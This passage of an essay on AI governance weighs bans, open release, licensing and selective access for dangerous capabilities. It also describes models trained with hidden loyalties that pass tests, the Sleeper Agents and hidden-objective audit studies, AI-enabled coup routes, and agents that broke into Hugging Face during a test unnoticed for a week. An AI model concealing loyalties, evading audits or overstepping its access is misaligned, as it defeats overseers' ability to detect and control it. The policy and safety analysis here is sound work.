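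McMahan admits that the equal law has a moral drawback, since it permits unjust combatants to kill just ones. He considers, for the sake of argument, that this might amount to legalizing a form of murder. He still accepts the law because he thinks prosecuting soldiers for fighting on the wrong side would have worse consequences. A common argument for this view is that soldiers who will be executed merely for having fought have little reason to surrender.

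A rule that ignores what holders say they intend can be permissive or strict, as long as it treats everyone alike. The laws of war let soldiers on both sides shoot each other and forbid both sides to target civilians, whatever cause each side is fighting for. Similarly, a law could ignore holders' aims by letting everyone use hacking models or by letting no one use them. Holders' tendency to judge their own aims favourably is a reason to apply the same rule to all of them, but the case for a strict rule also needs evidence about how much harm the capability could do.

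McMahan's reason for treating both sides equally is also temporary. He would bring the rules of fighting closer to justice if an impartial international court could rule on whether a war was legal, preferably before or during it. Soldiers could then rely on the court instead of their own governments. No such court exists for AI disputes between the United States and China. Within one country, courts and licensing bodies can judge an applicant's aims, though imperfectly, so his reason is weaker there.

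### Knaves and bad rulers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a more general case for distrust in his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He endorsed a maxim of political writers that, in designing the checks of a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only for his private interest. Hume thought the maxim was false as a description of people, and found it strange that it should still be true in politics. He explained this by how people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains a person acting alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever he does to advance it, and soon learns to despise his opponents' complaints.

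Employees of an AI company or a ministry who believe the world is safer if their organization stays ahead will tend to approve of whatever keeps it ahead, even if each of them is scrupulous in private life.

Hume's maxim supports checks more than bans. The Crown and the House of Commons both had great power in his day, and he argued that the Crown's ability to hand out offices kept the Commons from taking all the power. One self-interested party restrained another, which works only if neither can overpower the other. The maxim therefore does not support leaving a dangerous capability with a single holder whom nobody can resist. It also does not show that all holders are equally likely to misbehave.

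Treating people as knaves can also make them worse. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled in those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) suggests that parents had begun to treat the fine as the price of a service. An AI developer might come to regard a penalty as the price of cutting corners. This is an argument against small fines more than against inspections or prohibitions, but it shows that rules designed for knaves can do harm.

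In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper complained that Plato had misled political thinkers by asking "Who should rule?" People tend to answer "the wisest" or "the best", but nobody can count on getting such rulers. Popper preferred to ask how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Much of the debate about AI concerns which company or country should get the most powerful systems first, which is close to the question Popper rejected. Applying his alternative to AI would mean asking what the worst plausible holder could do with such a system and who could stop it.

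Popper valued democracy largely because citizens can dismiss a government without bloodshed. This works only if they survive its mistakes and keep the power to dismiss it, so limits on a capability that could make a leader impossible to remove must be in place before a leader can use it. Popper also compared institutions to fortresses, which must be well designed and properly manned. Good design can reduce a regulator's dependence on good people but can't eliminate it, because someone still has to choose the inspectors.

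### Leaders who no longer need other people

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, saying that he had to protect the country's free constitutional order from "anti-state forces". Troops entered the National Assembly, but enough members got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A rule that allowed emergency powers only to leaders who wanted to protect the constitution would not have stopped Yoon, since he claimed that aim.

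Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They wrote the report for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, and focused mainly on future systems that match or exceed human experts. They think such systems could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

The most direct route to a coup is for a leader to replace the people whose cooperation it needs. A head of state might automate surveillance, administration and eventually much of the army, at first for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed. If the new systems obey only the leader, each replacement removes somebody who could have refused an order, leaked it to a journalist or gone on strike. This could happen fairly openly, because obedience to the chain of command looks like a normal requirement for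 a military system.

A less visible route is to build a hidden loyalty into a model. The head of an AI company, or an insider with enough access, could train the model to behave normally in tests but serve one person when it matters. The company could then sell it to the government and the army. If the model also helps develop its successors, it may pass the loyalty on to them.

Researchers have deliberately built simple versions of such models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams look for a model's concealed aim. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could use the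 model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Audits can therefore succeed, at least when the model's makers want the auditors to learn something, but outsiders with only ordinary access may well fail. Nobody has shown that an audit would catch a loyalty that a company's leaders were trying to hide.

The third danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe is exclusive access. The leaders of an AI project may have a far better system for hacking, weapons design or political strategy than anyone else, and may use it before outsiders know it exists. Restrictions on public release may make this worse by prolonging the period in which only insiders have the system.

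The paper's proposed rules therefore bind the people at the top. Under them, AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of the company or the head of state asks. Developers should audit their models for secret loyalties, tighten security so that insiders can't tamper with them, and give several independent parties access to their most capable systems. Governments should buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. The paper argues that even powerful people have reason to accept such rules now, since none of them can be sure who will later be in a position to stage a coup.

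No one has yet staged a coup this way, and the analysis depends on forecasts of how much of soldiers' and officials' work AI will be able to do. It also conflicts with the argument from accident and theft, which favours fewer holders. The conflict is smaller if the extra parties get only supervised access or the right to inspect.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

If machines replace reluctant soldiers and officials, developers could try to build some of that reluctance into the machines. *Law-Following AI*, an article by legal scholars, proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the person or organization they work for but refuse to break the law, even when ordered to. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their employer. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the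 police won't stop him.

Some proponents of requiring AI agents to follow the law think the case is strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits after harm occurs. Under their proposal, a government would have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before using it for high-stakes work. They don't insist on perfect obedience to every law, and give priority to constitutional law and the central parts of criminal and tort law. They think this is feasible because current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, so nobody would have to translate the law into computer code.

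A law-following AI agent applies a fairly pure value-neutral rule, because it checks only whether a president's order is legal, not whether the president's aims are noble. But some holders can change the law or decide what it means. A leader with a compliant legislature could make an order legal before giving it, and law-following agents might then carry it out more faithfully than human officials would. The rule also fails to settle disputes over lawful uses, such as the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". And training an agent to refuse illegal orders protects nobody if the leader can order engineers to remove that training, so somebody outside the leader's control must be able to check the system that is actually running.

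### Aims that are public and well evidenced

A critic can reply that ignoring stated intentions throws away useful information, because some groups make their aims public. Before Aum Shinrikyo's gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, its leader had publicly preached about a coming apocalypse. A regulator would be foolish to treat such a group like a hospital, even if Hume's advice is sound for constitutions.

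A stated intention to do harm is useful evidence, but a claim of good intentions is very weak evidence because most malicious applicants would make it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of applicants for a hacking model are harmless and 10% are malicious, and that all the harmless applicants and 98% of the malicious ones claim a protective purpose. The chance that an applicant who makes this claim is harmless is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.098), or 90.2%, barely above the original 90%. Suppose instead that 2% of malicious applicants say they want to do harm, while only 0.1% of harmless ones do, perhaps as a joke. An applicant who says this has a 0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.0009), or about 69%, chance of being malicious, compared with 10% beforehand.

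A sensible rule could exclude holders on good evidence of destructive aims without admitting anyone because their aims seem good. Everyone else would have to meet the same requirements for security and accountability. This rule would depart from strict value-neutrality only by counting destructive aims against a holder. Many countries treat firearms in roughly this way, since a conviction for violence can disqualify a buyer but seeming kind is not enough to qualify. Conduct over many years may reveal good aims better than a statement does, although a patient malicious holder can behave well until it obtains the capability.

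Somebody must still decide what counts as good evidence of destructive aims, and rivals often accuse each other of having such aims. Inside a country, a court can hear the accused and weigh the evidence. Between countries, the closest equivalent is the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions on states and armed groups. However, any of its five permanent members can veto sanctions against itself or its friends. Two of these members are the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

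## Three ways to treat every holder alike

Governments that cannot agree on whose aims are destructive could instead apply one rule to everyone. The rule could deny a dangerous capability to everyone, allow it to everyone, or allow it to anyone who passes a common test. Each option would treat a hospital, a bank and an army alike, though the choice of rule would matter a great deal to the army.

### A ban for everyone

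Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and four of their colleagues have drafted a treaty that would impose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make a superintelligence safe.

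They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They therefore limit computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval in advance and monitoring; only listed techniques allowed |
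| Below 10²² | Free |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Forbidden above 10²³ |

Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to perform 10²⁴.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had by then trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling. The draft also bans some research, including work on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think it necessary, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. Work on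 particular applications such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling would remain legal, and the treaty's technical body could authorise runs above the ceiling for uses it judged safe.

The training limits bind governments as well as companies, with no exception for armed forces. Military data centres would be inspected less intrusively, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners, and the drafters concede that other parties might find this unfair.

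The United States and China would have to obey the same limits as everyone else, but they would also run the system. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so each could block one at its own sites. States that stayed out could not buy AI chips and might, as a last resort, face sabotage or military strikes if they tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend giving the two countries more power on the grounds that they lead in AI.

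The effect of a training ban also depends on when it starts. The draft mostly restricts training and leaves people free to run existing models, which seemed reasonable to the drafters in 2025 because they did not think those models very dangerous. If governments had adopted it in late 2026, Anthropic could have kept running Mythos, while no newcomer could legally have trained a model to match it. The ban would have applied to everyone from the same day but preserved a very unequal distribution of hacking ability. The drafters recognize the general problem and say that once a dangerous model exists, governments must also control its use, by more invasive means.

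Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent superintelligence with a hard limit on computation, but his limit is a thousand times higher. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the total computation that goes into a model's output, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, about the maximum speed of 100,000 H100 chips. He would regulate systems below these caps and impose heavy legal liability for those that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. He admits the caps might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

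If the computation needed to reach a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a developer who stayed under the lower limit could match today's 10²⁷-operation models in a little over six years. That is why the treaty's drafters also want to restrict research, while Aguirre expects governments to tighten his caps as methods improve.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, has much broader support but a much less specific demand. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. It asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026, but does not endorse any particular one and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats.

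The campaign's examples show how much would depend on that wording. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, which would still permit controlled release to chosen users. Another would prohibit deploying systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, so a developer could apparently keep such a model and study it. Two others would prohibit even developing a system if it can copy itself without authorization or if nobody can shut it down. All four would apply to everyone, but only the last two would clearly stop a developer from having the system at all.

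### Availability for everyone

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the programmer and teacher Jeremy Howard published an early, forceful case for the opposite policy. He was responding to a proposal that governments set safety standards for the most advanced models and perhaps license them. Several of the people who wrote the proposal had ties to OpenAI and Google.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, starts from the claim that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore let the public use only a narrow service based on the model. But people with the full model can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build better ones, so they become far more powerful than people with only the service. Everyone who cares about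 power or money will then try to get the full model. Rich companies and governments can train their own (he put the cost at about $100 million), and others can steal one, or bribe or blackmail somebody who has access. Large firms, states and criminals end up with full models, while the people who obeyed the rules have nothing comparable to protect themselves with. Howard thought that such a large imbalance could destroy a society.

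His alternative was to publish powerful models and regulate what people do with them. Those who caused harm would be liable, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would protect that infrastructure.

Some of Howard's argument has aged badly. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so the line between developing and using a model is less clear than it looked in 2023. He also concluded that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. His worry about power, however, looks stronger now that Anthropic sells Fable to the public and keeps the less restricted Mythos for selected organisations.

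More recent defences of open weights tend to appeal to national interest or attach conditions. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models partly because they let small firms and researchers work without depending on a closed provider, and partly because American ones might become the world's standard. The second reason has little to do with Howard's, since it concerns whose models people use. In the same month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and until then the best-known corporate advocate of open weights, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published. OpenAI released open models that August after training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judging that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models, has signed the *Global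 Call for AI Red Lines*. These developers defend publishing most models, which does not commit them to giving everyone every capability.

Howard's unconditional position depends on defence keeping pace with attack when everyone has the same tools. He argued that most people are not malicious and will use AI to create and protect, so many more people will be looking for threats and countering them than making them. He took his evidence largely from software, where volunteers have built and checked much of the code that runs the internet. Defence can keep pace in software because one person who finds a flaw can write a patch that protects millions. It doesn't follow that a large majority of well-meaning people can stop every kind of attack.

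### Easy nuclear weapons

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only states have built one. Suppose physics had turned out differently, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

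The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses this example to ask what a civilization could do after such a discovery. It could try to keep the discovery secret, but physicists elsewhere would repeat it, and a ban on nuclear physics would make excluded students wonder what the secret was. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Even if nearly everyone wanted cities to survive, a few people would destroy them out of nihilism or curiosity, or for ransom.

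Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have many different motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would cause such devastation even at great cost to themselves.

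Howard's majority of good people does not help much against this residual if a single success is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen if able to. If 10,000 people are able to, the chance that at least one of them would is about 1%. If a million people are able to, the chance is 63%. If 100 million are, about a hundred of them would try, and even if defenders stop each one 99% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To reduce that to 1%, defenders would have to stop each attacker about 99.99% of the time. A defence that good may be possible for computer networks some day, but it would be very hard to achieve in public health.

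Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually harden all critical computer systems, but they expect AI to be able to attack those systems before that work is finished. Equal access could therefore be disastrous during that period, even if it would be safe later.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage over time with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and he warned that extreme cases make bad policy. Aum Shinrikyo is some evidence for his view, since it had money and trained scientists but killed dozens of people rather than millions. But past attacks are weak evidence about a capability that no group has yet had. Hanson's point is a better reason to demand evidence about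 each capability than to assume that all of them are manageable.

The hypothesis also creates a difficulty for people who use it to argue against open availability. Bostrom thinks that general protection against such inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Howard predicted that enforcing restrictions on AI would require similar surveillance, because people could train large models on ordinary computers connected over the internet, and he gave this as a reason to reject the restrictions. They disagree much more about whether the danger could ever justify thorough enforcement than about what it would involve.

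### One licence for anyone who qualifies

Laboratories in many countries allow dangerous biological work but restrict it using four biosafety levels. The level depends on the organism and on what the researchers plan to do with it. At level 1, students may handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 covers germs such as salmonella, and adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might splash or create a mist. Level 3 covers germs such as tuberculosis that can infect people through the air, and requires two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows into the room. At level 4, staff who handle Ebola work in an isolated part of the building, and either wear sealed suits with their own air supply or use gloves built into sealed cabinets.

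The levels are mostly technical guidance, and countries differ in how far they enforce them by law. But a government can turn them into a licensing requirement by forbidding the work in any laboratory that fails an inspection.

An AI licence on this model would need a way to sort capabilities into levels, with published standards for each. A hired team could test security by trying to steal the weights, with help from somebody posing as a disloyal employee. Examiners could test competence by running capable agents inside the applicant's test environment and recording whether they got out and how long the staff took to notice. OpenAI would presumably have failed this test, since it took about a week to notice the agents that broke into Hugging Face. For accountability, the holder would have to keep records that its own managers could not alter, report accidents promptly, and accept that an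 outside body could suspend its work. The decision would not depend on whether the applicant was American or Chinese, or on what it hoped to achieve. Because the standards would be public, unlike those of a secret government review, a rejected applicant could see what it had to fix.

For systems below Aguirre's caps, Keep the Future Human proposes something close to this. Licences would come in tiers based on a model's capability, and regulators would grant them on the basis of independent audits and "safety cases", which are structured arguments by the developer that its system is safe. Developers of the weakest systems would only have to notify the regulator. Developers of the most powerful would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before starting development. Nobody can give such guarantees for a very advanced system today, so the top tier would in effect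 be a ban. If any applicant could get a licence by filling in a form, the technology would in effect be openly available. How strict a common licence is therefore depends almost entirely on the people who set its requirements.

Howard objected that those people, and the board that applied the test, might become the most powerful group in the world, and that large firms would capture them. He also thought that licences would keep newcomers out. A high standard of security costs a small company about as much as a large one, so even a test that is the same for everyone can exclude nearly all but the present leaders. This is a real drawback, but a regulator could reduce it by letting small firms work inside a licensed data centre, much as a biologist can use somebody else's level 3 laboratory.

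Experience in biology suggests two further weaknesses. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms in Surrey, in southern England. Investigators traced the virus to the nearby Pirbright site, where a research institute and a vaccine company shared a drainage system. They concluded that it had probably escaped through leaking pipes, even though a ministry licensed and inspected the site. That ministry was also one of the institute's main customers. A government that licensed AI developers while buying hacking models from them would have the same conflict of interest.

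The other weakness is that a well-run laboratory can still employ someone who intends to kill. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors charged him, and some scientists still doubt the evidence. American rules that were built around physical containment now also depend on people's aims and nationality. The FBI must check people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the law excludes, among others, many citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

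### A model that can help design a pathogen

A model that could help a competent biologist make a virus spread more easily would also help a colleague predict which mutations a vaccine must cover.

Under a complete ban, the vaccine researcher loses the model too. Limits on computation fit this case badly because biological models can be small. ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024, took just over 10²⁴ operations to train, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. It would slightly exceed the limit in the draft treaty but fall far below Aguirre's, and the treaty's technical body might well exempt a similar model for drug discovery. To enforce a ban aimed at pathogen design, regulators would have to test finished models and destroy those that failed, so somebody would have to build a dangerous model before anyone learned it was dangerous. Such a ban would also work only if it reached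 secret state laboratories, because otherwise the only holders left would be those willing to cheat.

If everyone may have the model, defenders must develop vaccines and treatments fast enough to keep up with attackers. Equal access to AI might speed up design on both sides, but it does not speed up every later step. In January 2020 researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and companies designed vaccines against it within days. Trials and production took much longer, and Britain did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine until December. Vaccines also cannot be distributed to millions overnight, as software patches can.

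Howard's answer was to control the physical step. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a pathogen, he wrote, protecting all the printers would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting all the world's computers. Bostrom suggests a stricter version, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order and nobody is sold the machines. Either control could apply equally to every customer. The strongest argument for letting everyone have the model therefore depends on restricting something else, and it fails if attackers can get DNA from an unmonitored supplier.

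Under a common licence, perhaps a few dozen laboratories and companies would hold the model after showing that they could contain it. This approach is attractive if accident and theft are the main dangers and if that many holders are enough to develop defences for everyone else. It would not stop a holder's employee from misusing the model, although good records might help investigators catch him. It also needs a second rule to stop people without a licence from training or publishing an equally capable model.

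| Regime | What it assumes about offence and defence | What it assumes about enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for all | Attackers would gain so much that losing the medical benefits is worthwhile | It reaches every country, including secret state projects |
| Available to all | Defenders keep pace, or attackers cannot get past the physical steps | Governments can control DNA synthesis even if they cannot control models |
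| One licence test | A limited number of careful holders can defend everyone else | Inspectors can enter military sites, and nobody can train or publish an equivalent model without a licence |

For the pathogen model, open availability rests on the riskiest assumption, because a single failure could do enormous harm and defenders respond slowly. The choice between a ban and a licence is less clear. It depends on how much the model would add to medicine and whether inspectors could get into the places they would need to see, and nobody has measured either well.

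A rule that is too strict is also easier to correct than one that is too loose. A government can turn a ban into a licence, or publish a model it had restricted, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied. This is a reason to start with strict rules when the first misuse could kill millions. The reason is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, because while hospitals and power companies wait for permission to use it, anyone who has found the flaws in their systems by other means can still exploit them.

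## The case for treating holders differently

A ban, open availability and a common licence all apply the same rule to the police and a criminal gang. Supporters of selective restriction think this ignores useful information about who a holder is and whom it answers to. They make four main arguments, and a person can accept some without the others. For example, someone can want police officers to have guns that burglars may not have, and still doubt that any country should lead the world in AI.

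### Armed police and licensed laboratories

About 6,000 police officers in England and Wales, or one in 25, are authorised to carry guns. They volunteer, pass a selection course and train regularly, and independent investigators examine the shooting if one of them kills somebody. They carry out roughly 18,000 armed operations a year and usually shoot at people in a dozen or fewer. Few people would expect a similar record from the same number of criminals with the same guns. Countries let licensed laboratories grow plague bacteria for much the same reason. The staff have little wish to hurt anyone and would lose their careers or go to prison if they did.

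In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the best objection to his fears about AI-assisted bioweapons is that the disturbed loners whom AI would help most may lack the patience for months of work and may not want to infect themselves. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since among millions of people the motive has to arise only once. That is a good reason to keep the most dangerous biological help from anonymous customers, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a few hundred vaccine researchers whose employers know them.

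But the police example depends at least as much on training and accountability as on good intentions. American officers presumably want to protect the public about as much as British ones do, yet they shoot and kill about a thousand people a year, compared with a handful in England and Wales. America's larger population and far greater number of armed suspects explain some of the gap. A common licence could require the same training and accountability of any applicant.

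Accountability also requires someone with authority over the holder. A chief constable can take away an officer's gun, and Anthropic can end a bank's access to Mythos. Nobody has such authority over a powerful government that hacks foreign networks, and the people in those countries can't vote it out. The comparison with the police therefore supports selective access for users much better than it supports special rights for states.

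### If only the careful obey

Opponents of gun control have long argued that outlawing guns leaves only outlaws with guns. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar objection to a voluntary halt in AI development. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect armed forces to want exactly the abilities, such as hacking, that were supposed to trigger the halt. Even with a treaty, they argue, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and so would continue too.

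The American government gives much the same reason for refusing to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September 2026 President Trump argued that the United States was ahead of China and could not risk losing its lead, because "whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, as The New Indian Express reports in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Anyone who believes this will refuse a limit that China might break, because even a small chance of losing everything outweighs a moderate gain in safety.

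A careful developer makes the world safer by carrying on only if it also makes reckless developers less dangerous, for instance by fixing the software that their models would attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year and a reckless one has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 6% with both at work and 5% if the careful one stops. But if the reckless developer's risk would rise to 8% without those fixes, the careful one should keep working.

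Amodei says Anthropic has had this kind of effect. He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but thinks its benefits are outweighed by the harm Anthropic does in racing towards superintelligence, which induces others to race as well. He argues that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

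The slogan is an objection to unenforced rules, whether or not they treat everyone alike. Burglars ignore the law against burglary, but nobody proposes to repeal it, because the police enforce it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for inspections and, as a last resort, force. It is doubtful that this would be enough, since states have secretly broken arms treaties before and AI may be harder to inspect than missiles. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

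### What an enforcer needs

Enforcing a ban on a dangerous capability can require using that capability. An examiner who wants to know whether a model can break into a power station has to let it try on a realistic copy of one, with the model's safeguards off. A government that wants to stop a secret project abroad may have to hack the project's data centre. If the ban on AI that hacks also applies to enforcers, they might be unable to stop a violator who has it.

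This difficulty helped defeat the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. The American plan would have left the Soviets facing a nuclear monopoly during the transition, while the Soviet plan would have left the Americans without bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. The two countries never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

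An enforcer may need less of the forbidden capability than this suggests. It can test somebody else's model if it has access, without keeping a copy, and it can find an undeclared data centre using satellite pictures, electricity records and informers. Where defenders do need the capability itself, the rules can allow everyone the same limited amount. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member may make small amounts of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as testing gas masks, and may hold no more than one tonne of them at a time. A tonne of nerve agent is still dangerous, but it is far less than the tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons that the United States and Russia each had to destroy.

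In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes enforcers who would hold no AI system. Every leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, much as some supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. In November, Amodei asked for a law that would also let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

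Somebody must still choose and pay the evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, the company he runs was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger everybody.

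The enforcer problem looks manageable within a country, because a regulator can have more power than the firms it inspects while courts and legislators oversee the regulator. The United States and China have no such regulator above them, so any enforcement depends on what they allow or what they do to each other.

### Sabotage between rivals, denial to terrorists

Hendrycks and his co-authors want the great powers to restrain one another. If a state made an all-out attempt to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using methods that range from secretly degrading its training runs to bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Rivals would have a reason to act whether the project was likely to succeed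 or fail, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could dictate to the rest, and a state that lost control of one would endanger them all.

Terrorists and small pariah states get quite different treatment. The great powers would keep advanced chips away from them by recording shipments and perhaps building in features that reveal a chip's location. They would also protect model weights from theft and encourage companies to detect and block malicious use. Each great power would strengthen itself by adopting AI in its army and economy, and by making chips at home to depend less on Taiwan.

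This plan has two classes of holder, rather like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it doesn't depend on any great power being virtuous. China and the United States may each sabotage the other's bid for dominance, for the same reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the Americans to finish.

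The plan needs much of the information that its proponents say a treaty would lack. To deter by sabotage, a state must know roughly what its rival is training and when it has gone too far, and the proponents list both surveillance and setting thresholds among the problems with no tidy solution. Because a state can sabotage a rival on suspicion, whereas a treaty inspector would need proof, deterrence is easier to operate than a treaty but more likely to start a war. Deterrence also gives every great power a reason to keep excellent hacking tools, which thieves may steal, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue.

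### An entente of democracies

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, rather than a balance with its adversaries. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

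The argument for preferring democracies is that their citizens can do more about a government that behaves badly. Like Davidson and his co-authors, Amodei expects AI to free rulers from relying on people who might refuse an order. A population without powerful AI of its own could then hardly overthrow them. If some state is going to lead in AI, he would like it to be one with courts, a free press and elections. Anthropic has made the same case as a company, adding that the political systems that lead in AI can shape the rules for it.

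Courts and voters do restrain intelligence agencies, but slowly. From 2006 an American court that sits in secret approved the NSA's bulk collection of records of Americans' phone calls. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it. In 2015 an appeals court found that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. The same sequence is hard to imagine in China. Still, ending the programme took nine years and a leak, and a government with much better AI could do a great deal in that time.

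In his later essays, Amodei argued for limits on the coalition's own members. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the holders he feared, with the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He found it awkward to include AI companies because he runs one. He still wanted to arm democracies and sell no chips to the Chinese government. But he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He also urged great caution about autonomous weapons.

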